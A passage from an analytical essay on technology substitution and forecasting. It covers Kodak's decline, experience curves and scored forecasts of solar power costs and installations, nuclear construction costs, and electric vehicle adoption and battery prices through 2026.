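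Fujifilm faced the same loss of film sales and survived. It used its knowledge of chemistry and coating to make other materials, and it moved into pharmaceuticals and cosmetics. Its digital cameras do not explain its survival, because their share of world shipments fell from 19% in 2000 to 7% in 2005.

Kodak had tried to diversify much earlier. In 1988 it paid $5.1 billion for Sterling Drug, hoping to find medicines among its own 500,000 chemical compounds. The purchase set off a wave of mergers among drug companies, which made Kodak's research effort look small by comparison, and the debt limited what Kodak could invest. In 1994 it sold the drug business to concentrate on imaging. It also spun off Eastman Chemical, which has since become a major producer of chemicals and plastics. Diversification therefore did not guarantee survival, and Kodak had abandoned it by the time film sales collapsed.

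### How much inertia mattered

Many scholars instead blame inertia, arguing that Kodak's managers protected film and could not imagine a business without it. Mary Tripsas and Giovanni Gavetti's 2000 study of Polaroid, an important source for this view, found that managers kept applying beliefs from the old business to the new technology. Polaroid, like Kodak, earned its profits from film. Its chief executive, Gary DiCamillo, said in a 1997 interview that people would still need printed pictures and that "unless there is a consumable component, the business model falls apart".

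Kodak's own records contain plenty of evidence that it was reluctant to give up its old business. In the late 1970s someone asked Douglass Harvey, the head of Sasson's division, whether the digital camera project should continue, and he replied, "Yes, and I hope you will fail." Vinokurova and Kapoor accept that managers tried to postpone the change in amateur photography and cinema film, their most profitable markets. In 1996 Kodak launched the Advanced Photo System, a new type of film, and described it in its annual report as the most far-reaching achievement since colour film. Perez's printers depended on the old idea that profit comes from what customers buy after the machine, although Kodak tried charging less for the ink.

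Shih calls the criticism "overblown" and notes that Kodak set up a separate digital division, as management experts recommended. Yet Shih also describes managers from the film business fighting for control of digital sales, and concedes that the company did not fully foresee how digital cameras would affect photo printing. Shih has an obvious interest in the verdict, as do several of the people Vinokurova and Kapoor interviewed. Their interviewees include Fisher and Shih, so the two accounts are not independent. Vinokurova and Kapoor also note that Kodak often rewrote its business description in regulatory filings, which they take as a sign that managers were open to change. This is weak evidence, because a company can change how it describes itself without moving much money.

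Companies with no film business to protect also struggled in digital cameras. The electronics company Kyocera stopped shipping them in 2005. Minolta, an old camera maker, merged with the film maker Konica in 2003, and the combined company left the camera business three years later. Pentax lost its independence in 2008. Canon and Sony did much better, so skill and speed clearly affected who won. Kodak might have kept more of the market, or found another business sooner, if its managers had been less attached to film. But margins on digital cameras were low even for the winners, so a quicker Kodak would still have had to become much smaller or move into a different business.

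### How the forecasts turned out

The 1978 forecast correctly predicted, more than twenty years ahead, the decade in which digital cameras would replace film. But a decade is too wide a range for a company deciding when to close a factory. If film had given way in 2001, Kodak would have needed to act several years earlier than if it had lasted until 2009. Kodak also made many plans and predictions over half a century, so one success is little evidence of forecasting skill.

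Forecasts from the 1990s varied widely. Fisher expected a fast change, while DiCamillo said in 1997 that nothing major would happen in the next two years, and perhaps not by 2000. In 2000, digital cameras made up about a quarter of unit sales and overtook film cameras in value, so DiCamillo was too cautious. In the late 1990s, the research firm Future Image forecast a digital camera market of $10 billion by 2000. Lyra Research forecast $4 billion by 2001, as Tech Monitor reported in about 1998. The dollar results below are CIPA's yen figures converted at each year's average exchange rate, and they may understate sales at retail prices.

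| Forecast | Did it happen? | Date | Size | Abruptness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kodak, 1978: digital replaces film in the 2000s | Yes | Right, within ten years | Right that film would give way; no sales figure | Not predicted |
| Fisher, 1990s: digital will come fast | Yes | Too early, but no year given | No figure | Partly right: a late start, then about six years |
| Future Image, late 1990s: $10 billion by 2000 | Yes | About three years too early | About $4 billion in 2000 | Not predicted |
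| Lyra, about 1998: $4 billion by 2001 | Yes | Right | Close, at about $4.5 billion | Not predicted |

Once sales had taken off, at least two forecasts were too low. In 2001 InfoTrends expected digital cameras to make up 63% of world camera sales by 2006. That would have been about 53 million digital cameras if total sales had stayed at 84 million, and CIPA's members passed that number in 2004. In early 2005 Lyra expected annual shipments to pass 100 million in 2008, according to Daily Research News Online's *Europe Leads Digital Camera Boom* (2005). By CIPA's count, they passed 100 million in 2007.

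## How falling costs drove solar power

Forecasts of solar power are easier to score than forecasts of digital cameras, because several organisations have published them almost every year, with dates and numbers. Most were too low. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) estimates that the cost of solar power has fallen more than a thousandfold since panels first went on sale in 1958, and that the energy they supply grew by an average of 44% a year for thirty years. Forecasters who extended the past trend in costs were more accurate than those who used detailed models of the energy system.

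### The experience curve

Written as a formula, the experience curve is

cost = C1 × Q^(−b)

Q is cumulative production, C1 is the cost of the first unit, and b sets how steeply the cost falls. Doubling Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). The *learning rate*, the percentage by which the cost falls with each doubling, is therefore 1 − 2^(−b). A learning rate of 20% corresponds to a b of about 0.32.

Analysts usually measure solar production in watts and use total installed capacity to approximate the total ever produced. *14th Snapshot of Global PV Markets* (de l'Epine, 2026) gives installed capacity as 41 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2010 and 2,974 GW at the end of 2025. A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Capacity therefore doubled about 6.2 times. At a learning rate of 20%, the cost should have fallen to about a quarter of its 2010 level.

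The cost of installing solar power has fallen 88% since 2010, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency (Kizhakedath, 2026, *Solar PV Installation Costs Fall 88% Since 2010*). That leaves it at 12% of the original cost, half the cost implied by the curve. To fall that far in 6.2 doublings, the cost had to drop by about 29% with each one.

The price of modules, or finished panels, fell even further. Modules sold for roughly $2 a watt in 2010. By July 2026, some Chinese modules cost less than 0.70 yuan a watt, or about 10 US cents, Kim reported in the Korean newspaper Electronic Times (2026). A drop of about 95% implies a learning rate of nearly 40%, but some of the drop reflects a glut. Huang (2026) reported in *China's solar slump deepens, raising warning signs for energy storage* that much of China's solar supply chain had lost money for three straight years, so the drop in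 prices overstates how far manufacturers' costs fell.

A forecaster in 2010 would also have had to guess Q, the total installed capacity. The world added 17 GW that year. If it had kept adding that much each year, the total would have reached only about 300 GW by 2025, fewer than three doublings. At the same 20% learning rate, costs would have fallen by about half. Anyone who underestimates future installations will therefore underestimate the fall in cost, even with the right learning rate.

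### How wide the error bars should be

People usually draw an experience curve as a single line, without an error range. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) worked out how large the errors should be. They assumed that each year's change in the logarithm of cost depends on that year's growth in cumulative production, plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so the cost can drift away from the original line and never return.

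If production grows steadily, the variance of the error in a forecast made τ years ahead is

σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

where σ is the typical size of a yearly shock and m is the number of yearly changes in the data. The first term comes from shocks that have not happened yet. The second comes from getting the slope wrong, which matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. Lafond and colleagues then allowed for shocks that partly carry over into the next year, which raises the variance by a bit more than a third.

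About forty years of solar module prices give a learning rate of 23% and yearly shocks of about 15%. If production keeps growing at its past rate, the central forecast based on these figures is that the price will fall to 30% of its starting level in ten years, with a 95% range of 9% to 97%. Even for one of the steadiest trends in energy, forty years of data could not rule out a decade with almost no fall in price. With only six years of data and shocks of the same size, the variance of the forecast would be more than twice as large.

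Lafond and colleagues tested the method on past records for 51 products, including transistors, aluminium and beer. They fitted the curve to six years of data, forecast up to twenty years ahead and compared the forecasts with what happened, repeating this from each possible starting year. The errors were about as large as the theory implied. A simpler rule, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, did almost as well because cumulative production of most of these products grew at a fairly constant rate and so doubled at fairly regular intervals.

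The test favored experience curves in two ways. It used actual figures for later production, which a real forecaster would not have. The products also came from earlier studies of experience curves, which Lafond and colleagues warn probably biased the sample. According to Way and colleagues, the inflation-adjusted cost of most technologies has stayed roughly constant. Coal, oil and gas cost about what they did 140 years ago, and capturing carbon dioxide has not become cheaper in fifty years of commercial use. Learning rates also vary widely among products that do improve. In Lafond and colleagues' data, they are about 5% for wind turbines and 45% for transistors, so a forecaster cannot safely use one product's rate for another.

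A good fit also doesn't show that making more panels lowers their cost, because cheaper panels sell better, which would produce the same pattern. Way and colleagues treat experience as a stand-in for research and other effort that does reduce costs. Whether production itself lowers costs matters more to a government deciding whether to subsidise solar power than to someone who only wants to extend the trend.

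### Why energy models overstated costs

Governments and climate scientists rely on computer models called integrated assessment models, which combine energy, the economy and the climate. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of the cost of building solar power from nine teams that used these models. The average projected fall between 2010 and 2020 was 2.6% a year and the largest was under 6%, but the cost actually fell by 15% a year.

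Over ten years, the average projection would have cut the cost of solar power to 77% of its 2010 level, but it actually fell to about 20%. Total capacity doubled a little over four times in that decade, so an experience curve with a 20% learning rate would have given 39%. That is nearly twice the actual cost, even though the calculation uses installation figures that nobody had in 2010.

Many of the models already contained an experience curve, but their builders added limits. Some set a floor on costs, and some capped how fast countries could build solar power. Many of these models assume a planner who can see the whole future and knows that building panels makes them cheaper, so without limits the planner would build them impossibly fast. But nobody knew where the limits should be, and every one of them made solar power look more expensive or slower to spread. Actual costs have since fallen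 below several of those floors.

Modellers call their results "projections" to show that they are not meant as forecasts. Way and colleagues agree that treating them as forecasts would have been a mistake. But they point out that the results guide climate policy, so the assumptions behind them have consequences whatever the results are called.

Way and colleagues contrast the models with a 2010 forecast that used an experience curve and came much closer to solar costs in 2020. Doyne Farmer, one of the two people who made that forecast, also co-wrote their paper and Lafond's, so the forecast's success is weaker evidence for the method than an outsider's would be. The tests on many products are stronger evidence.

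### Forecasts of installations

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes some of the most widely used forecasts of how much solar capacity the world will add. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* reports its 2021 forecasts, and pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* reports its October 2025 forecasts. The figures below for capacity actually added in 2021 and 2022 come from de l'Epine, and those for later years come from the IEA.

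| Forecast made | Year forecast | Forecast (GW added) | Outcome (GW added) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2021 | 145 | 173 | 16% too low |
| 2021 | 2022 | 162 | 242 | 33% too low |
| October 2025 | 2025 | Nearly 600 | 605 | Very small |
| October 2025 | 2026 | Slightly fewer than in 2025 | 547 (estimate) | Right direction, but too small a fall |

The errors for 2021 and 2022 are partly due to differences in counting. De l'Epine works for a research programme under the IEA that counts more capacity than the agency itself does. For 2020, the programme counted 146 GW and the IEA counted 135 GW. Adjusting for that gap reduces the errors to about 9% for 2021 and 28% for 2022.

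The counts differ even more for 2025. The agency's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) puts additions at just over 600 GW, and its later estimate is 634 GW. The trade association SolarPower Europe counts 664 GW, according to pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026), and de l'Epine counts 698 GW, including 90 GW that is an "expert guess". Some countries do not record every rooftop system. Others record the alternating-current power a plant can send to the grid, which is usually less than the direct-current power its panels can produce.

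The IEA's 2021 forecasts were too low because it assumed slow growth. It expected installations to rise by 7% in 2021 and 12% in 2022, but by de l'Epine's count they rose by 18% and 40%. Commercial forecasts were also too low. In 2019 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected yearly installations to level off at 120 to 125 GW through 2024, but the world passed that level in 2020 and added 554 GW in 2024. The research company BloombergNEF came closer in early 2021, when its optimistic forecast for 2022 was 221 GW. It expected a large expansion of factories, from refined silicon to finished modules.

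Assumptions about policy also push forecasts too low. If a forecaster counts only the subsidies that governments have already approved, the forecast shows installations leveling off when those subsidies expire, but governments have often renewed them. At the end of 2020, the United States extended its solar tax credits by two years, and Wood Mackenzie raised its forecast for 2021 to 2024 by 17%.

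The IEA has long said that the scenarios in its main annual report, the *World Energy Outlook*, are not forecasts, since each shows what would follow from a given set of policies. That is a fair defence of the scenarios, but it does not apply to the figures in the table, which the agency published as forecasts. The good result for 2025 does not show much skill, because only three months of the year remained when the agency made that forecast.

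### Smooth in percentages, sudden in gigawatts

Solar power's growth looks steady or explosive depending on the scale of the chart. These are de l'Epine's figures:

| Year | Added (GW) | Total at year's end (GW) | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 30 | 102 | 42% |
| 2015 | 51 | 231 | 28% |
| 2020 | 146 | 780 | 23% |
| 2022 | 242 | 1,202 | 26% |
| 2023 | 429 | 1,674 | 39% |
| 2024 | 554 | 2,276 | 36% |
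| 2025 | 698 | 2,974 | 31% |

Total solar capacity grew by between 22% and 42% in every year from 2012 to 2025, so its growth looks close to a straight line on a logarithmic chart. But the world installed more gigawatts in 2024 and 2025 combined than in all the years through 2022.

The biggest jump came in 2023, when yearly installations rose by 77%. Whether this was a discontinuity depends on which earlier trend it is compared with. Installations grew by about 25% a year from 2010 to 2022, and at that rate the 2023 increase would have taken 2.6 years, so it came 1.6 years early. A straight line through the 2010 and 2022 figures rises by about 19 GW a year. At that rate the increase would have taken ten years, so it came nine years early, just short of what AI Impacts would call a substantial discontinuity. The percentage trend fits the earlier data far better, so 2023 was a year of fast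 growth but not a discontinuity.

Solar power has only begun its takeoff, measured by its share of electricity. It supplied just over 8% of the world's electricity in 2025, or about 2,800 terawatt-hours, according to pv magazine's account of the IEA's figures. Carbon Brief's *IEA: Renewables will be world's top power source 'by 2026'* reports that wind and solar power together supplied 1% in 2005, 4% in 2015 and 15% in 2024. World demand for electricity rose by nearly 3% in 2025, or roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours, while solar power supplied 600 terawatt-hours more than in 2024. Its growth has therefore mostly met new demand rather than forced existing power stations to close. Makers of photographic film were in a similar position in the late 1990s, when digital cameras were selling but film sales had not yet fallen.

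Some countries are much further along. De l'Epine estimates that panels can now meet about 30% of electricity demand in Greece, Spain and Pakistan. Growth has also been much less smooth in individual countries than worldwide. Germany installed more than 7 GW a year from 2010 to 2012, but less than 2 GW a year in the middle of the decade, after it cut its subsidies. In 2025 it installed 17 GW. Someone who fitted an S-curve to German data in 2015 would have concluded that solar power there was near its ceiling.

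In *National growth dynamics of wind and solar power compared to the growth required for global climate targets* (2021), Aleh Cherp, Jessica Jewell and colleagues looked for such slowdowns by fitting S-curves to national records and identifying the countries where growth had stopped accelerating. Solar power's peak growth in those countries was typically 0.6% of total electricity supply a year, with the middle half of countries between 0.4% and 0.9%. Countries that started later moved through the early stages faster but did not reach higher peak growth rates, so the researchers doubted that the whole world could match the fastest countries.

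Solar power has since grown faster worldwide than it did in most of those countries. The 600 terawatt-hours added in 2025 equalled at least 1.7% of the world's electricity, nearly three times the typical national peak. One year's gain is not quite comparable to the peak of a fitted curve, but that difference is too small to explain the gap. The early countries had paid much more for panels, so their peak growth rates were a poor guide to how fast later buyers would adopt solar. Cherp, Jewell and colleagues' finding that acceleration eventually ends has held up better, because solar growth in China stopped accelerating in 2026.

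### The fall in 2026

In October 2025 the IEA expected solar installations to slow slightly between 2026 and 2028, mainly because of policy changes in China and the United States. In November 2026 it estimated a larger fall than it had expected, with the world adding 547 GW that year, 14% less than its revised figure for 2025 (Øvrebø, 2026, *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*).

After years of forecasts that were too low, other forecasters also had to lower their figures during the year. pv Europe's *Global solar installations hit record 664 GW* reports that in mid-2026 SolarPower Europe expected installations to fall 8% to 612 GW. Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026) reports that BloombergNEF expected 649 GW in August and 556 GW at the end of November, its third cut of the year.

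China accounts for most of the fall in solar additions forecast for 2026. It installed 368 of the 605 GW that the IEA counted worldwide in 2025, according to pv magazine usa's *Solar PV led world energy demand growth in 2025* (2026). That June, the government stopped guaranteeing new solar plants a fixed price for their power and made them compete in auctions. Developers rushed to finish before the deadline, and installations dropped in the second half of the year. BloombergNEF now expects China to add 243 GW in 2026, 37% less than in 2025. SolarPower Europe's forecast implies that the rest of the world will add about 14% more than before, although the data company GlobalData also blames the fall on policy changes in the United States and Pakistan, according to Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026).

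The new rules were public by October 2025, so forecasters could have expected a sharp fall. S&P Global did, predicting in its outlook for 2026 that China's installations would drop from about 300 GW to about 200 GW, measured as power sent to the grid. Before the end of 2025, Kumar reported the forecast in *Global solar additions set for first decline in 2026*.

Market saturation may be another cause, besides policy. BloombergNEF thinks that several large markets are now reaching saturation, with plants having to switch off for more hours to avoid overloading the grid. Panels in a region all produce most around midday, so each new one adds to the surplus at that time and lowers the price paid for their power. Solar power's advantage therefore shrinks as its share grows, whereas the threshold model assumed that a product's advantage does not depend on how many people already use it. Cheaper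 batteries or new power lines could keep the advantage from shrinking by moving the surplus to other hours or places. Batteries are spreading quickly, with 108 GW of new storage in 2025, 40% more than the year before.

Forecasts for the rest of the decade are now fairly flat. The IEA expects 632 GW of installations in 2030, down from nearly 700 GW in its forecast a year earlier, and BloombergNEF expects 658 GW. The IEA forecasts 3,600 GW in total from 2026 to 2031, more than half of it in large plants (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). That averages 600 GW a year, slightly less than the agency's revised figure for 2025. Near-flat forecasts have been wrong before, but installations are now falling, and a large country has withdrawn the support that drove them.

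### Why solar costs were predictable and nuclear costs were not

Solar panels are small and nearly identical. The capacity added in 2025 is equivalent to about 1.7 billion panels of about 400 watts each. A factory that makes millions of panels can change one step, measure the result within weeks and copy whatever works. No single improvement accounts for much of the total fall in cost, which helps explain why the cost trend has been steadier than the success of any one company or design.

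Panels also sold while they were still very expensive. They powered satellites first, and later remote telephone relays, pocket calculators and homes far from the grid, where the alternative was often a diesel generator or a long power line. The price at which panels became worth buying varied widely among these uses, so each fall in price brought in another group of customers. Such a wide range slows the switch to a new technology, but it also gives manufacturers steady growth in sales, which provides the experience they need to cut costs further.

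When solar panels were still far too expensive to compete with ordinary power stations, Japan, Germany and later China subsidized them by guaranteeing high prices for solar electricity or helping people buy panels. These subsidies created most of the demand during the years that a forecast based on a 2010 experience curve would have covered. The fall in costs therefore depended partly on political support, which nobody could have predicted from past prices.

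Nuclear power shows that fast growth alone does not bring costs down. Way and colleagues note that it grew about as quickly in the 1970s as solar, wind and batteries have in recent decades. But its costs did not fall, and its output levelled off. A forecaster in 1975 who looked only at output growth would have had about as good a case for nuclear power as for solar power decades later, although the difference was already visible in costs.

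Lovering and colleagues, in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), found that costs rose steeply in the United States and more mildly in France, but fell in South Korea, which built similar reactors one after another. A reactor takes years to build on site, and countries have often changed their designs and safety rules between plants or even during construction. The world has built only several hundred power reactors in seventy years, so builders have had far fewer chances to repeat their work than solar manufacturers have. South Korea's record suggests that the cost increases elsewhere were partly due to how countries built reactors, rather than to anything fixed in the technology. In a 2021 working paper, Way and colleagues calculated that replacing fossil fuels mainly with nuclear power would cost far more than replacing them quickly with renewables,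 but that result depends on nuclear costs continuing to follow the trend seen in most countries.

### How the solar forecasts turned out

| Forecast | Did it happen? | Date | Size | Abruptness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy models: solar costs fall by 2.6% a year on average, 2010 to 2020 | Yes | Right decade | Far too small; the fall was 15% a year | Not predicted |
| Wood Mackenzie, 2019: installations top out at 120 to 125 GW a year through 2024 | No | Passed in 2020 | Far too low; 554 GW in 2024 | Missed the surge |
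| IEA, 2021: 145 GW in 2021 and 162 GW in 2022 | Yes, installations rose | Right | 16% and 33% too low | Missed the acceleration |
| IEA, October 2025: a slight slowdown from 2026 | Yes | Right so far | Too small; the fall is about 14% | Sharper than predicted |
| S&P Global, 2025: China's installations fall by a third in 2026 | Yes | Right | Close; BloombergNEF expects 37% | Right |

Extending the exponential trend in installations would also have been inaccurate. To illustrate their method, Lafond and colleagues assumed that total capacity would keep growing at its past rate of about 37% a year. From 2015, that gives about 5,600 GW by the end of 2025, nearly twice the real figure. But this overestimate is less than one doubling of capacity, so at their learning rate of 23%, it would have made a cost forecast only about a fifth too low.

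## How electric vehicles spread

Electric cars are older than mass-produced petrol cars, and companies and governments tried several times to bring them back before batteries became cheap. Each time, buyers lacked something that later buyers had.

### The early failures

In 1900 American factories built about 4,200 cars, of which nearly 1,600 were electric and fewer than 1,000 ran on petrol. The rest used steam. Electric cars were quiet and started without a hand crank, but their heavy lead-acid batteries gave them a short range, and few homes outside the cities had electricity. Petrol cars then improved faster. Cadillac introduced an electric starter in 1912, and Ford cut the price of the Model T from $850 in 1908 to under $300 by the mid-1920s. Electric cars fell from more than a third of production to almost none, which is hard to reconcile with Fisher and Pry's assumption that a new technology,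 once it begins to replace an old one, goes on to replace it completely.

In 1990 California's air-quality regulator ordered the largest carmakers to make 2% of the new cars they sold in the state emission-free by 1998, and 10% by 2003. General Motors, whose prototype had encouraged the regulator, began leasing a two-seater called the EV1 in December 1996. The quota made carmakers offer electric cars, but it did not result in a good battery. The first EV1 still used lead-acid batteries and had a range of under 100 miles. Carmakers fought the rule, and the regulator dropped the 1998 target and later weakened the rest. GM built about 1,100 EV1s, then took them back and crushed most of them. The company and its former customers disagreed about how many people wanted one.

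Better Place, a company founded in 2007, tried to solve the problems of range and cost together. Drivers bought the car but rented the battery, and could swap an empty one for a full one at a station in a few minutes. The company raised more than $800 million and built station networks in Israel and Denmark before enough carmakers had agreed to make compatible cars. Only one model, a Renault saloon, could use the stations, and Better Place had sold fewer than 1,500 of them when it went bankrupt in 2013.

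President Barack Obama's goal of a million electric cars on American roads by 2015 relied on carmakers' production plans. Those plans included about 500,000 Chevrolet Volts, but GM had sold fewer than 90,000 in the United States by the end of 2015. Total sales of plug-in cars had reached only about 400,000 by then and did not pass a million until 2018, mainly because batteries still cost too much.

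### The price of a battery pack

As the underlying metric, forecasters usually quote the price of a lithium-ion battery pack per kilowatt-hour (kWh) of storage. *New Record Lows for Battery Prices* (McKerracher, 2025) gives inflation-adjusted averages from BloombergNEF's yearly survey of $1,474 in 2010 and $108 in 2025. *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (Energy-Storage.news, 2025) has the survey's figures for 2023 and 2024, and *Global EV Battery Prices to Drop 3% in 2026, BloombergNEF Forecasts* (EVXL, 2025) has its forecast for 2026. For 2015, *Electric vehicles to be 35% of global new car sales by 2040* (BloombergNEF, 2016) gave $350 for car batteries, or about $475 in 2025 money. That report assumed that 60 kWh would take a car 200 miles, so the last column shows the price of a pack that size.

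| Year | Price per kWh | Cost of a 60 kWh pack |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $1,474 | $88,000 |
| 2015 | $475 | $28,500 |
| 2023 | $139 | $8,300 |
| 2024 | $115 | $6,900 |
| 2025 | $108 | $6,500 |
| 2026 (forecast) | $105 | $6,300 |

After inflation, the price of battery packs fell by about 20% a year from 2010 to 2015 and by about 14% a year over the next ten years. Yet electric cars made up less than 1% of world car sales in 2015, and they took off only after that, when battery prices were falling more slowly. The early falls took about $60,000 off the price of a car's pack, but the pack still cost $28,500 in 2015, which made the car too expensive for most people.

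The same percentage fall in battery prices now takes less off the price of an electric car. A 10% fall would have saved $8,800 on a 60 kWh pack in 2010, but in 2025 it saved about $650, less than 2% of the price of a $40,000 car. In the threshold model, the electric car's advantage therefore grows by less each year, even if battery prices keep falling at a constant percentage rate.

### Cheap to buy or cheap to own

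An electric car reaches purchase-price parity when it costs no more to buy than a similar conventional car. Lifetime-cost parity, which also includes fuel and maintenance, usually comes earlier because electric cars are generally cheaper to run. In 2016, BloombergNEF forecast that battery-only cars would reach lifetime-cost parity without subsidies by the mid-2020s.

Many private buyers look mainly at the purchase price. In a 2025 survey of 3,000 EU citizens, cited in the IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026), many said they would not pay more for a battery-only car than for a comparable conventional one. The median amount they would pay was around €20,000, but fewer than 10% of the battery-only models on sale in Europe cost less than €30,000.

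In China, adoption in 2025 followed the price gap closely. Small electric cars were so cheap that they had displaced nearly all conventional ones. Battery-only SUVs had just reached the same average price as conventional SUVs, and electric models took over 55% of SUV sales. Among medium-sized cars, where buyers still paid a little under 15% more for a battery-only model, electric models took just over 40%. These shares include plug-in hybrids, which have both an engine and a battery that charges from a socket. Even so, the pattern is close to the threshold model's prediction that about half of buyers switch when the two products are equally good value.

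Similar price gaps can go with very different sales. Small battery-only cars in Germany cost about 20% more than conventional ones in 2025, a gap not much larger than that for medium-sized cars in China, but electric models had less than 15% of the German small-car market. In Indonesia, electric cars cost around 40% more and still reached 15% of sales, a higher share than in the United States. Indonesia had exempted battery-only cars from import duty and value-added tax, and manufacturers rushed to import them before the duty exemption ended.

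McKerracher says battery prices are a big part of why electric cars still cost more than conventional ones in Europe and North America. Packs averaged $84 per kWh in China in 2025, and cost 44% more in North America and 56% more in Europe. On a 60 kWh pack, that adds about $2,200 in North America and $2,800 in Europe. But American buyers paid nearly 25% more for a battery-only SUV than for a conventional one, or about $10,000 on a $40,000 car, so the regional difference in battery prices explains perhaps a quarter of that gap. German buyers have also moved towards SUVs and larger models since 2021, and the IEA estimates that the average battery-only car there would otherwise have been roughly 20% cheaper in 2025.

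Lifetime cost matters more to businesses. An electric truck costs two to three times as much to buy as a diesel one, but in China its lifetime cost is already competitive, and one in four trucks sold there in 2025 was electric, according to the IEA. Norway's share was also 25% in the first eleven months of 2026 (Øvrebø, 2026, *Hver fjerde nye lastebil elektrisk i år*), but a state agency there pays up to 60% of the extra cost.

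### Charging, models and taxes

The average battery-only car can travel almost 380 km on a charge, while drivers in many countries average about 40 km a day. Most drivers therefore need somewhere to charge overnight more than they need a bigger battery. BloombergNEF (2017) expected electric cars to make up only about a third of the world's cars in 2040, partly because of a lack of home charging. In Japan, electric cars made up less than 3% of sales in 2025 despite subsidies, partly because many people live in apartments with little private parking and partly because Japanese carmakers have long preferred hybrids that don't plug in.

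Buyers also need a model they can afford, and a wide choice of models doesn't guarantee one. Nearly 30% of the car models on sale in the United States in 2025 were electric, about three times their share of sales. More than 85% of those electric models were large cars or SUVs, and fewer than 20% had a starting price below $40,000, roughly the median price of a conventional car. In Vietnam, almost 40% of new cars were electric, though a single company, VinFast, sold nearly all the electric ones. It offered small, cheap models.

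The effect of government support is easiest to see when it ends. New Zealand removed its discount for clean cars, and electric car sales fell by 70% in 2024. Canada ended its rebate at the start of 2025, and electric cars' market share fell from nearly 17% to 11%. American tax credits ended after September 2025, and electric car sales in the fourth quarter were 45% lower than a year earlier, though this exaggerates the drop because some buyers rushed to purchase before the deadline. All three declines happened while battery prices were falling.

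Government support can also make the switch to electric cars happen sooner. Turkey taxed battery-only cars at 10% and conventional ones at 45% to 80%, and the electric share of sales rose from just over 1% in 2022 to more than 20% in 2025. When the government raised the tax on some battery-only models to 25%, electric car sales dipped for a few months and then recovered. In the European Union, electric car sales had stagnated until carmakers had to meet a stricter limit on carbon dioxide emissions in 2025. Carmakers introduced cheaper models, and the electric share rose in 24 of the 27 member states, compared with 13 the year before.

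Manufacturers can comply with an electric-car quota even when sales fall short of it. Britain required 28% of new cars to be emission-free in 2025, but battery-only cars made up 23%. Manufacturers complied by borrowing credits from future years and earning extra credits.

### One technology, very different dates

Carmakers in every country could buy lithium-ion batteries, and battery prices fell everywhere, but electric vehicle sales took off at very different times in different countries. The 2025 figures below come from the IEA, and the earlier ones are rounded from registration and sales data. All figures except those in the second row include plug-in hybrids.

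| Share of new car sales | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 75% | 88% | 92% | 97% |
| Norway, battery-only | 54% | 79% | 89% | about 96% |
| China | 6% | 29% | 49% | 55% |
| European Union | 11% | 22% | 21% | 27% |
| United States | 2% | 8% | 10% | 10% |

Battery-only cars passed 10% of new car sales in Norway in 2014, when battery packs cost more than four times as much as in 2025. The United States had reached only about 10% by 2025, even with plug-in hybrids included. The main difference was tax. Norway taxed the purchase of conventional cars heavily and exempted battery-only cars from both that tax and value-added tax, so the two cost buyers the same there years before they did anywhere else. Norway still took about eleven years to go from 10% to 90%, nearly twice as long as the same shift took for digital cameras.

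China's switch began later but has been faster so far. Battery-only cars made up a little over two-thirds of its electric car sales in 2025 and about 37% of all new car sales. Cheap batteries and fierce competition between manufacturers have made the switch less dependent on subsidies. Before incentives, nearly 70% of the battery-only cars sold in 2025 were cheaper than their conventional equivalents, up from around 50% in 2021.

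Combined sales figures for battery-only cars and plug-in hybrids can hide a change in either. In France, battery-only sales rose by almost 15% in 2025 while plug-in hybrid sales fell by 25%, so the combined share barely moved. *Elbil-rekordene faller i Europa* (Øvrebø, 2026) reports that battery-only cars took 47% of sales in France, 38% in Germany and 34.3% in Britain in November 2026, all records. Denmark's electric share passed 90% that month, according to *Rekordmåned* (Frølich, 2026), and Norway's battery-only share was 97.7%, according to *Gut 20.000 neue E-Autos* (2026).

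War in the Middle East contributed to the European surge by raising oil prices. At April's prices, an EU driver saved 35% more on fuel by going electric than in 2025. In the second quarter, sales grew strongly in Europe, South Korea and Australia, but demand was weaker in China and the United States, according to the IEA's *Quarterly sales of electric cars break records in several key markets* (2026). The war may have brought the switch to electric cars forward by a year or more in some countries, and forecasts based on battery prices could not have included it.

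Electric adoption also differs by vehicle type within a country. In August 2026, 98.7% of Norway's new cars were battery-only, but only 44.9% of its new vans were electric (Ackx 2026, *Norway's new cars are 98.7% electric. Its new vans are 44.9%*). Diesel's share of van sales had risen sharply before a tax increase.

Electric cars, including plug-in hybrids, rose from about 1% of worldwide car sales in 2016 to 25% in 2025, when battery-only cars made up about 16%. A substitution curve drawn through the 1% and 25% figures reaches 33% in 2026, 50% in 2028 and 90% by 2034. In mid-2026 the IEA (2026) expected 29% for the year, so growth has already fallen behind the curve. Sales have risen by about 3.5 million cars a year since 2021, so their percentage growth has slowed. The IEA's long-range scenarios put electric cars at around half of sales in 2035.

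The mix of cars on the road changes much more slowly than new-car sales because cars, like farm horses, stay in use for years after buyers have switched to something else. Only about 5% of the world's cars were electric at the end of 2025, and even in Norway the figure was little more than a third.

### How the forecasts turned out

Tony Seba, an entrepreneur who lectured at Stanford, made the best-known optimistic forecast by comparing carmakers to Kodak. In *Clean Disruption of Energy and Transportation* (2014), he likened petrol to film, because customers have to keep buying both, and predicted that carmakers would have "their Kodak moment sooner than they think". He expected petrol cars to be unable to compete by 2025 and the disruption of energy and transport to be over by 2030.

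Digital cameras are an imperfect comparison for electric cars. Another digital picture costs almost nothing, whereas another mile in an electric car still uses electricity and wears out the tyres. A car also costs much more than a camera, and charging it requires equipment that many buyers do not have at home.

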